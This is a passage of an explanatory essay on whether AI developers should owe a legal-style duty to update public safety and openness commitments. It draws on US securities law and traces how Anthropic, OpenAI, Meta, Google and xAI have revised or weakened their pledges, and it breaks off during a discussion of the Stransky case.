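# Should AI developers owe a duty to update their public safety and openness commitments?

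## What a duty to update would require

A duty to update is an obligation to revise a public statement that was true when made but has become misleading because of later events or decisions. The idea comes from United States securities law, though federal appeals courts disagree about whether the duty exists even there. It could also apply to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Developers have made many voluntary public commitments about how they will test a model before release, what they will publish, who will oversee their decisions and when they would pause. They have since changed a number of these plans. A duty to update would require a developer that changes course to say so and revise its earlier statement.

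### One pledge and three duties

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces in January that it will give 15 percent of its computing power to safety research for the next three years. Its executives mean it. AI research depends heavily on computing power, so the figure gives outsiders a rough idea of how much safety work the company can do. By September a new model is behind schedule, and the executives decide to cut safety research's share to 5 percent and use the other 10 percent for training. They tell only the teams concerned. The January announcement stays on the company's website.

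The duty to correct concerns statements that were false or misleading from the start. Suppose the January announcement also said that safety research had received 12 percent of computing power the year before, and in March an engineer finds that the true figure was 7 percent because the count included machines that product teams were using. Nobody lied, but a duty to correct would oblige the company to tell people that it had misinformed them. *An Issuer's Duty under Rule 10b-5 to Correct and Update* (Rosenblum, 1991) traces the wide acceptance of this duty to a dispute over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The manufacturer, A.H. Robins, had indicated in two annual reports and a prospectus that the device was safe and effective. Shareholders complained that the company did not correct those statements after an unpublished research report reached a less favourable conclusion, and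 a federal court in New York held that the rule against securities fraud covered such a failure.

The September decision is different because nothing the company said in January about its plans was false at the time. Only a duty to update could require a new statement. *The Duties to Correct and Update* (2015), an article by the law firm Akin Gump, warns that people often confuse the two duties. The Dalkon Shield court came close to confusing them when, as Rosenblum points out, it described its holding in words that fit updating, although the facts called for correction.

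Updating would take little effort. A dated notice giving the old share, the new share and the month of the change would be enough. Replacing "15" with "5" on the web page without comment would probably not be, since everyone who had read the January text would stay misinformed. Deciding when an update is due is harder. Public companies in the United States file reports every quarter, so the legal argument is usually about whether a company must disclose a change before its next report. A safety pledge has no such schedule unless a statute sets one, so the January page could mislead people for years.

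The duty to perform is the duty to do what one promised, which here means giving safety research 15 percent for three years. A developer can fully satisfy the duty to update while breaking the duty to perform. If it publishes its notice on the day of the September decision, it leaves nobody with a false belief, but safety research still gets only a third of the promised share.

### Which statements can become untrue

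The January sentence was a promise, but the executives could have chosen other wordings, and the September decision would affect each of them differently.

| Type of statement | Example | Effect of the September decision |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "Safety research has 15 percent of our computing power." | It was still true in January, but it no longer describes the company |
| Forecast | "We expect safety research to use 15 percent next year." | The developer no longer expects this |
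| Intention | "We plan to give safety research 15 percent." | The developer no longer has this plan |
| Promise | "We will give safety research 15 percent for three years." | The plan has gone, and the developer will break its word |
| Aspiration | "We want to lead the world in safety research." | None that anyone could demonstrate |

A statement of present fact is true or false as of its date. In a case described in a practice note from the legal publisher Practical Law (2011), a court found that the drug company Sanofi-Aventis had no duty to update its statements about a product's safety, because they concerned only the safety information available at the time. An undated sentence on a live web page is harder to classify because readers will naturally take it to describe the present.

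Forecasts and statements of intention are partly statements about the speaker's own mind. A forecast is not a lie just because it turns out wrong, but "we plan to give 15 percent" is false when it is said if the executives have already settled on 5. Even a sincere statement of belief can mislead by omission. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, discusses a 2015 Supreme Court decision about Omnicare, a healthcare company that had said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The Court saw two possible complaints: that the company did not hold the belief, or that it held the belief but kept quiet about its own lawyers' doubts. The second complaint would apply to the January pledge if, say, the head of infrastructure had warned in December that the company would not have enough chips to honour it.

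A promise expresses an intention and also commits the developer to act on it. If the executives change their minds, anyone who still believes the company has that intention is mistaken, and a duty to update would correct the mistake. The commitment does not become untrue in the same way. The developer either keeps it or breaks it, which is why a duty to perform can apply to a promise but hardly to a forecast.

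An aspiration gives listeners almost nothing to check. Lawyers call this kind of vague praise or hope "puffery" because, in their view, no reasonable person would rely on it.

Rosenblum would confine the duty to update to statements worded as remaining valid after the day they are made. According to Practical Law, courts that accept the duty have mostly looked for a clear, factual statement about the future that remains "alive" in investors' minds. Under either test, the promise is the strongest candidate in the table and the aspiration the weakest, while forecasts and plans depend on how specific they are. Because the developer chooses the wording, it has considerable control over what it might later have to update.

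### The rule against securities fraud

Rule 10b-5 is the general American prohibition on fraud in buying and selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, issued it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The codified rule, the eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), makes it unlawful "to make any untrue statement of a material fact". It also forbids omitting a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's statements misleading "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made". The rule applies to "any person" and "any security", so it also covers companies that are not listed on a stock exchange.

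The wording about omissions is aimed at half-truths, statements that are literally true but mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that this part of the rule does not cover pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. In the Court's example of a half-truth, which Langevoort repeats, a seller of land tells the buyer about two possible new roads nearby but does not mention a third that might cut the property in two.

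A developer that had never mentioned what share of its computing power went to safety research, and then cut that share, would have committed a pure omission. For a half-truth, suppose that the developer's total computing power quadruples over the year, and safety research goes from 15 units out of 100 to 20 out of 400. In October the company truthfully announces that safety research has more computing power than ever. Anyone who remembers the pledge will draw the wrong conclusion. The original case, an honest statement in January and silence after September, fits neither description neatly, and the courts of appeals are divided on such cases.

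The rule does not mention private lawsuits, but courts have allowed them since the 1940s. An investor might buy shares in the developer in October and see them fall in December, when a newspaper reports the cut. GAO's *Securities Fraud Liability of Secondary Actors* (2011), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, lists six things, all of which she would have to prove to recover any money.

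- The developer made a misstatement or a misleading omission, and it was material, meaning that it would affect a reasonable investor's decision.
- The deception had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security. She must herself have bought or sold; someone whom the pledge persuaded to do neither has no claim.
- The developer acted with scienter, a wrongful state of mind. Intent to deceive qualifies, and most appeal courts accept recklessness. Executives who had merely forgotten about the January web page would have been careless, and carelessness is not enough.
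- She relied on the deception. For shares in an active public market courts presume this, on the theory that the price already reflects what the company has told the public, and the company may try to rebut the presumption.
- She has already suffered a measurable financial loss.
- The deception caused that loss, as opposed to, say, a general fall in technology shares.

### How much a change has to matter

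The leading authority on materiality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic's officers began merger talks with another company, Combustion Engineering, in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that any negotiations were under way. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, alleging that the denials had kept the share price down. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two companies have agreed on price and structure.

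The justices rejected that bright line and held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it had "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. For an event that may never happen, they adopted an approach from an earlier appeal court decision, which weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company.

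An unlikely event can matter more than a likely one if its effect is large enough. Suppose a company worth $1 billion is discussing a takeover that would add $400 million to its value. If the talks have a 10 percent chance of success, their expected value is $40 million, or 4 percent of the company's value. If the company also has a 90 percent chance of winning a contract worth $10 million, the contract's expected value is $9 million, or less than 1 percent.

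The arithmetic can aid thinking but doesn't settle the question. The U.S. Supreme Court spoke of "balancing" probability and magnitude, while NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a summary of the case, describes the test as multiplying them. The Court also quoted, with approval, an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality "into a numerical formula", and it expressly left earnings forecasts and projections out of its ruling. A three-year pledge of computing power looks more like a projection than like merger talks, so the Court's test fits it only loosely.

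In the computing case, probability matters only while the executives are still debating the cut. If in August there is a 30 percent chance that they will adopt it, an observer would discount its importance accordingly. After the September decision, only the size of the change is left to judge. A cut from 15 percent to 14.8 percent would hardly matter, and a duty that covered it could lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", as the Court has warned. A cut to 5 percent looks important, but a reasonable investor might be indifferent to it, or even welcome it, because the company has moved computing power from research that earns little to a product that it can sell. An official who put off an inspection because of the January pledge would see the cut very differently. To apply the test to the public, someone would therefore have to choose a different reasonable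 person to replace the investor.

### Why borrow from securities law, and where the fit is poor

In discussing half-truths, Langevoort asks why a sensible listener would assume anything beyond the literal truth of what a self-interested speaker has said. In ordinary bargaining, the listener can ask another question or walk away. His answer depends on trust and on how hard it is to check what the speaker says. If a stranger in a small town asks the way to a restaurant, and a local gives accurate directions without adding that it is closed, the stranger was entitled to expect the local to mention the closure. Langevoort thinks the law should presume the same cooperation from companies that address investors, especially when listeners have no practicable way to confirm that a statement is complete.

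Developers' audiences are in that position, and probably a worse one. Stock analysts can at least question executives on earnings calls. Nobody outside the developer can see how it divides its machines between safety research and training, yet people act on what it says about this. Because of the January pledge, a researcher joins the safety team, a hospital chooses the developer's model over a rival's, and a ministry postpones a regulation. All of them would want to know what happened in September, but none could find out on their own. This is the best reason for borrowing the concept, and it applies even if nobody has bought shares. Langevoort notes that the doctrine of half-truths is also well established in the common law of fraud, which applies beyond securities markets.

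The legal rules around the concept are harder to apply to AI developers' commitments than the concept itself. The statements in the Dalkon Shield case were about the safety of a medical device, but the plaintiffs were shareholders. A woman who used the device and owned no stock could not have sued under Rule 10b-5. Users, staff, governments and bystanders are in her position when a developer abandons a safety commitment. Many of them never read the commitment, and they have no market price to point to in place of proof that they relied on it. Their loss may be only a slightly higher chance of a future accident, whereas plaintiffs under the rule must show a measurable loss that has already happened.

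A duty to update that is owed to the public would also need a different basis from the one Rosenblum uses. Rosenblum derives the duties to correct and update from Supreme Court decisions about insider trading, under which a duty to disclose arises from a fiduciary relationship (one in which the law obliges a person to act in another's interest) or a similar relationship of trust. Company insiders have that relationship with their shareholders, but a developer has no obvious equivalent with a bystander, even if the bystander depends heavily on its care.

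There are four competing views on what developers should owe. One is that a developer need only correct statements that were false or half-true when it made them, and may otherwise change its plans without saying so. Another is that a developer must update a commitment when its plans change, for as long as people reasonably treat that commitment as current. Supporters of legislation want statutes that require developers to publish changes, so that nobody has to extend fraud law to cover them. The most demanding view is that developers should have to keep at least some of their commitments, not just announce changes to them.

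## How developers' safety and openness commitments have changed

The four views differ over what a developer owes when its plans change, and developers have handled such changes differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a dated note for every revision of its main safety policy, including the one that dropped its best-known promise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has explained some of its changes, but former employees and journalists found others that it had not announced. Google and its critics disagree about whether it broke a promise.

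### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic promised that if a model crossed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

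Anthropic also promised, in words quoted by the news site Firstpost, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But Anthropic loosened several related rules. It extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a requirement that its tests leave a sixfold margin between current models and a danger threshold. It also stopped promising,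 at ASL-2, to protect against distillation attacks, in which outsiders train a copy of a model on its answers. In other ways it made the policy stricter, adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and introducing written reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. For instance, it said the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than improve their tests.

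On its policy page that day, Anthropic also listed four ways it had not fully met the terms of version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had replaced some test tasks named in the policy without changing the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most a minimal risk to safety. It addressed three of the four partly by rewriting the rules. That is compatible with a duty to update, since the public learned about both the shortfalls and the new rules. Under a duty to perform, the late evaluations would still be a breach, though a trivial one.

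The next two revisions were smaller, and Anthropic's web page understates them. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also ended a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. The changelog includes this decision and gives as a reason that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups that match the levels. The note on the web page calls the revision "minor updates" and describes the additions, which made the policy stricter, but omits the dropped commitment.

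Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses would rarely come from an employee stealing a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

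### Version 3.0 and Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day, twenty-nine months after the original promise. In the introduction, Anthropic explains that the earlier policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

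Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had required it to do so, based on a prediction about its rivals.

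In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. The first is that the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. When the risk was unclear, the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it was hard to use unclear results to persuade other companies or governments to act.

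Anthropic also gave a political reason. It had hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time the most demanding safeguards came due, but it found that they had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Finally, it doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

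Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic has kept part of the promise in an appendix to its current text. It says it will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate its own research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must catch up with their precautions. Neither situation covers the case that worried Anthropic, a close race in which one serious rival is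 careless, though the old promise would have applied to it.

In the same revision, Anthropic gave up a commitment about its conduct and added several promises about disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades publicly, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments". It must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months and obtain outside review of some of them.

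*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, treats version 3.0 as an announced weakening and credits Anthropic with explaining it at length. Anthropic does seem to have explained its reasons fully, but notice of the change itself could have been easier to find. The announcement does not use the word "pause". The entry on the policy page calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and mentions the new roadmaps and reports but not the abandoned promise. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for every version from 3.1 onwards, but not for 3.0, which changed the most.

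People who had followed the policy closely also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily have formed a different impression. One reader replied that a promise does not count as a commitment if whoever made it can change it at any time.

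### Later versions, and Anthropic's own rule about updates

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, released on 2 April 2026, within six weeks of version 3.0, clarified two passages that outside readers had found unclear. The first, on the threshold for automated AI research, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant faster progress in AI or merely more productive researchers. Anthropic confirmed that it meant faster progress in AI. It also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.

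Version 3.2, on 29 April, strengthened outside control by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and it is hard to say whether the change weakened the commitment. The threshold in version 3.0 applied to models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold in version 3.4 applies to models that can stand in for scarce expert knowledge, which is probably harder for a model to do, but it requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

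Version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. It also increases openness in some ways and reduces it in others. Anthropic must now tell the public, at least in general terms, whenever it has removed material from a Risk Report. Within the company, fully unredacted reports now go to at least 200 employees, whereas the previous commitment was to share them with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributes the internal change to the sensitivity of some of the information and to the company's growth.

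The current policy contains something close to a voluntary duty to update. Anthropic commits to "publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" and to record what has changed. It also commits either to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This second rule lets Anthropic choose between performing and updating, the same distinction that mattered in the 15 percent example. The company appears to follow these rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or substantially modified. One is a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which Anthropic had planned to finish by January 2027 and completed in October 2026.

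Summaries elsewhere can lag behind the policy itself. On a general page about its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic writes that when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards". This is accurate, because the policy still lists company plans for each threshold, but it omits that those plans may fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry.

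### OpenAI's openness

OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. They wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents "with the world". They set no time limit and mentioned no exceptions.

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding announcement, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues, including Elon Musk, that as they came closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". The public saw that email only in March 2024, when OpenAI released it in response to Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its founding aims. If other founders already shared Sutskever's view, the announcement was a half-truth when they published it, but if they adopted that view later, they changed their plan without telling the public.

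In its Charter of April 2018, twenty-eight months after its founding announcement, OpenAI gave a general warning that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November.

The larger change came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI stated in its technical report that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". In its Charter, OpenAI had given safety, but not competition, as a reason to publish less. But OpenAI did not mark which parts of its 2015 announcement no longer described its practice.

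OpenAI has since moved some way back towards openness. In August 2025 it published the weights (trained parameters) of two language models, so that anyone could download and run them. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but it kept its most capable models closed.

### The 20 percent pledge

The 15 percent pledge in the hypothetical case resembles a real one. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent "of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

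Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, ten months after the pledge, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing interviews with people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The company had issued no notice changing the pledge, and outsiders learned of the trouble because a senior employee resigned and talked about it.

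The evidence does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had not said how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years, and more than three of those years remained in 2024, so a later increase could in theory have made up the difference. But after OpenAI dissolved the team, people who had relied on the pledge had good reason to want to know whether it still stood, and they could not find out from any published figure.

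### The revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 came with a changelog of twelve items, which makes it a useful example of what such lists contain.

According to *Silent Revision*, item 11 covers a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explained that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk to the world. The clause weakens the framework, but OpenAI disclosed it and promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it made.

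The same revision contained a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by adapting an existing one, for instance through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If the original model falls below the "High" capability threshold, the adapted model will not ordinarily need additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out within days. Anyone who compared the two documents carefully could find the footnote, but most people would not do that when the developer has supplied a detailed list of changes, because they are likely to assume that the list is complete.

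### Open weights at Meta

Meta was for several years the leading American advocate of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in which he wrote that "Meta is committed to open source AI" and argued that openness was good for software developers, for Meta and for the world. However, he had said in an interview that April that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

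A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns in a letter on "personal superintelligence" and wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2026 Meta kept its leading new models closed. The 2025 letter gave the public some notice of this, but Zuckerberg did not refer to the 2024 letter or identify which future models would be closed. A business building products on Meta's open models could not have told from it whether the next one would be available.

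### The White House commitments and Google's model card

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all sixteen companies. The commitments cover red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave), sharing information on risks, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on major social problems. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were not, so they are arguably still current.

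Google has faced accusations over its public reporting. In July 2023 it signed a commitment to publish reports on its significant new models, and the reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Journalists noticed within about a week. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

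In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating similar commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Whether it was depends largely on whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as a release, and on how soon a report must follow, since the pledge sets no deadline. Google never announced a change of policy and, by its own account, had not made one.

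Wang and colleagues set out to measure compliance with the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into thirty indicators, each taken from the commitments' own words, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording was a major source of disagreement.

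The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed a year after most of the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, whether the average is the 17 percent in the paper's abstract or the 22.9 percent in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir is among the eleven companies that score zero according to the introduction but has full marks in the detailed table. Companies also did badly on rewards for reporting flaws, with 34 percent, and on red-teaming, with 35 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The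 highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated content, overstates the industry's performance because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically.

A low score is weak evidence that a company broke its word. It means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, and seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. A company might protect its model weights very well and, for good reason, say little about how. High scores also have limits, because the researchers awarded points for steps in the right direction even when a company also took steps in the wrong one. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although it encrypts messages in a way that prevents it from detecting abuse.

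The study's larger limitation for the question of updating is that it covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a company used to do more or changed its plans without saying so. Google earned the point for reporting safety evaluations based on what it had published by December 2024, before the late Gemini model card came out the following spring. The researchers also report that companies often remove old documents from their websites, which makes changes harder to track. As a remedy, they suggest a regular public report, perhaps starting six months after a company makes its commitments, that matches each commitment with what the company has done.

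### Changes across the industry's safety frameworks

Comparing successive versions of a document avoids some of these problems, because both texts are public and researchers don't have to guess what happens inside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers had sometimes made their commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Elsewhere xAI replaced "would" with more discretionary wording and weakened a promise to notify others "immediately".

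*Silent Revision* also records whether the developer disclosed each weakened commitment. It sorts these changes into three groups: those the developer announced, those missing from the developer's own account of the revision, and those for which the developer gave no account at all. OpenAI's footnote on adapted models belongs to the second group and xAI's change on outside testing to the third. The study excludes changes with no practical effect, such as renumbered levels. It does count changes to a single verb, which can make an obligation optional without most readers noticing. In the earlier version of one framework, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through red-teaming, while in the later version it "may be updated if deemed necessary."

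Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic still came first in the index, with an overall grade of C+. That grade also covers areas such as current harms and information sharing, so it does not measure how well a company handles changes to its promises.

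Most developers already accept in principle that they should have a procedure for revising their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks it covered. xAI's was one of them, which suggests that having such a policy does not guarantee that a developer will explain its changes. Outside groups do some of the checking. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the watchdog group's public dashboard, which tracks changes and alleged violations, including its dispute with OpenAI over the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026.

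The table sorts the main cases by how the public learned of them. A change counts as announced if the developer itself described it before or when making it, even if the description was brief or hard to find. Some placements are debatable, especially Meta's, because its notice was very general.

| How the change became known | Change | Date | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced with reasons | OpenAI withholds the methods behind GPT-4 | March 2023 | Weaker on openness |
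| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 2.0 allows six months between full evaluations, up from three | October 2024 | Weaker |
| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 2.0 adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | October 2024 | Stronger |
| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 2.1 stops promising to define evaluations one level ahead (in the changelog, but not on the web page) | March 2025 | Weaker |
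| Announced with reasons | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | April 2025 | Weaker |
| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 2.2 excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard | May 2025 | Weaker |
| Announced with reasons | Meta says it will be careful about which models it opens | July 2025 | Weaker on openness |
| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 3.0 drops the unilateral promise to pause | February 2026 | Weaker |
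| Announced with reasons | Anthropic 3.0 introduces regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap | February 2026 | Stronger on disclosure |
| Announced without reasons | Anthropic 3.2 lets its Trust request external reviews | April 2026 | Stronger |
| Found by outsiders | OpenAI reportedly withholds computing power that it had pledged to its superalignment team | May 2024 | Weaker, if the reports are right |
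| Found by outsiders | OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for some adapted models | April 2025 | Weaker |
| Found by outsiders | xAI drops its commitment to outside testing of safeguards | August 2025 | Weaker |
| Disputed | OpenAI's later secrecy, against its founding statements of 2015 | From 2019 | Musk and OpenAI disagree about what the founders promised |
| Disputed | Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after release | April 2025 | Google denies any breach |
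| Disputed | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | The Midas Project alleges a violation of the safety framework |

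## The view that only false or half-true statements need correcting

OpenAI issued no notice changing its pledge of computing power to the superalignment team. On the least demanding of the four views, it did not owe anyone a notice. Only whether the company meant the pledge when it made it in July 2023 would matter. Supporters of this view ask a developer only to avoid lies and half-truths and to correct statements that were wrong from the start.

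### Why a change of plan is not a lie

Suppose a woman tells a colleague on Monday that she plans to drive to work all week, and on Thursday she takes the bus. She has not deceived the colleague, because she described her plans accurately when she spoke. Supporters see a developer's pledge the same way. If the executives in the computing example intended in January to give safety research 15 percent, their decision in September cannot make the January announcement deceptive.

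Readers also know that plans change. If a company releases new models every few months, a reader who finds its two-year-old plan should not assume it is still current. She can see from the date that it may be outdated, and she can ask the company whether it still holds. If the company refuses to answer, she at least knows not to rely on the plan.

A statement is also easier to date than a change of mind. In the computing example the executives make one clear decision, but real companies often change course gradually. A product team borrows some of the safety researchers' machines for two weeks, then keeps them for a quarter, and a manager promises to return them in the new year. By spring, safety research has had 6 percent of the computing power for months, although nobody ever decided to cut it. A court enforcing a duty to update would have to choose, with hindsight, the day the company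 abandoned its plan. A ban on deceit requires it to determine only what the executives knew and intended when they spoke. If they never meant to provide the 15 percent, fraud law already covers them. Some supporters add that a duty to update would make companies say less in the first place.

The argument about listeners works better for forecasts than for promises. People make promises partly so that others will count on them not to change their minds. A developer that says "we will" and specifies a three-year period is asking the public to discount its statement less than it would a forecast.

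### Stransky and the wording of the rule

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is the court most closely associated with this view. Many courts have been willing to consider a duty to update, and Mendelsohn and Brush (2015) call the Seventh Circuit "the major exception" in their Akin Gump article, *Duties to Correct and Update*.

The Seventh Circuit's *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995) concerned a diesel engine maker that had redesigned its engines in 1988 to meet new emissions standards. Alan Stransky, a shareholder, alleged that the new engines had design faults and that in each of the first four months of 1989 Cummins paid over 50 percent more in warranty claims than in the same months of 1987 and 1988. He also alleged that the directors discussed the problem in February but did not disclose it because they feared a hostile takeover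 and wanted to keep the share price up. In April the company issued two press releases indicating that the costs of the new engines were falling and that profit margins should improve.

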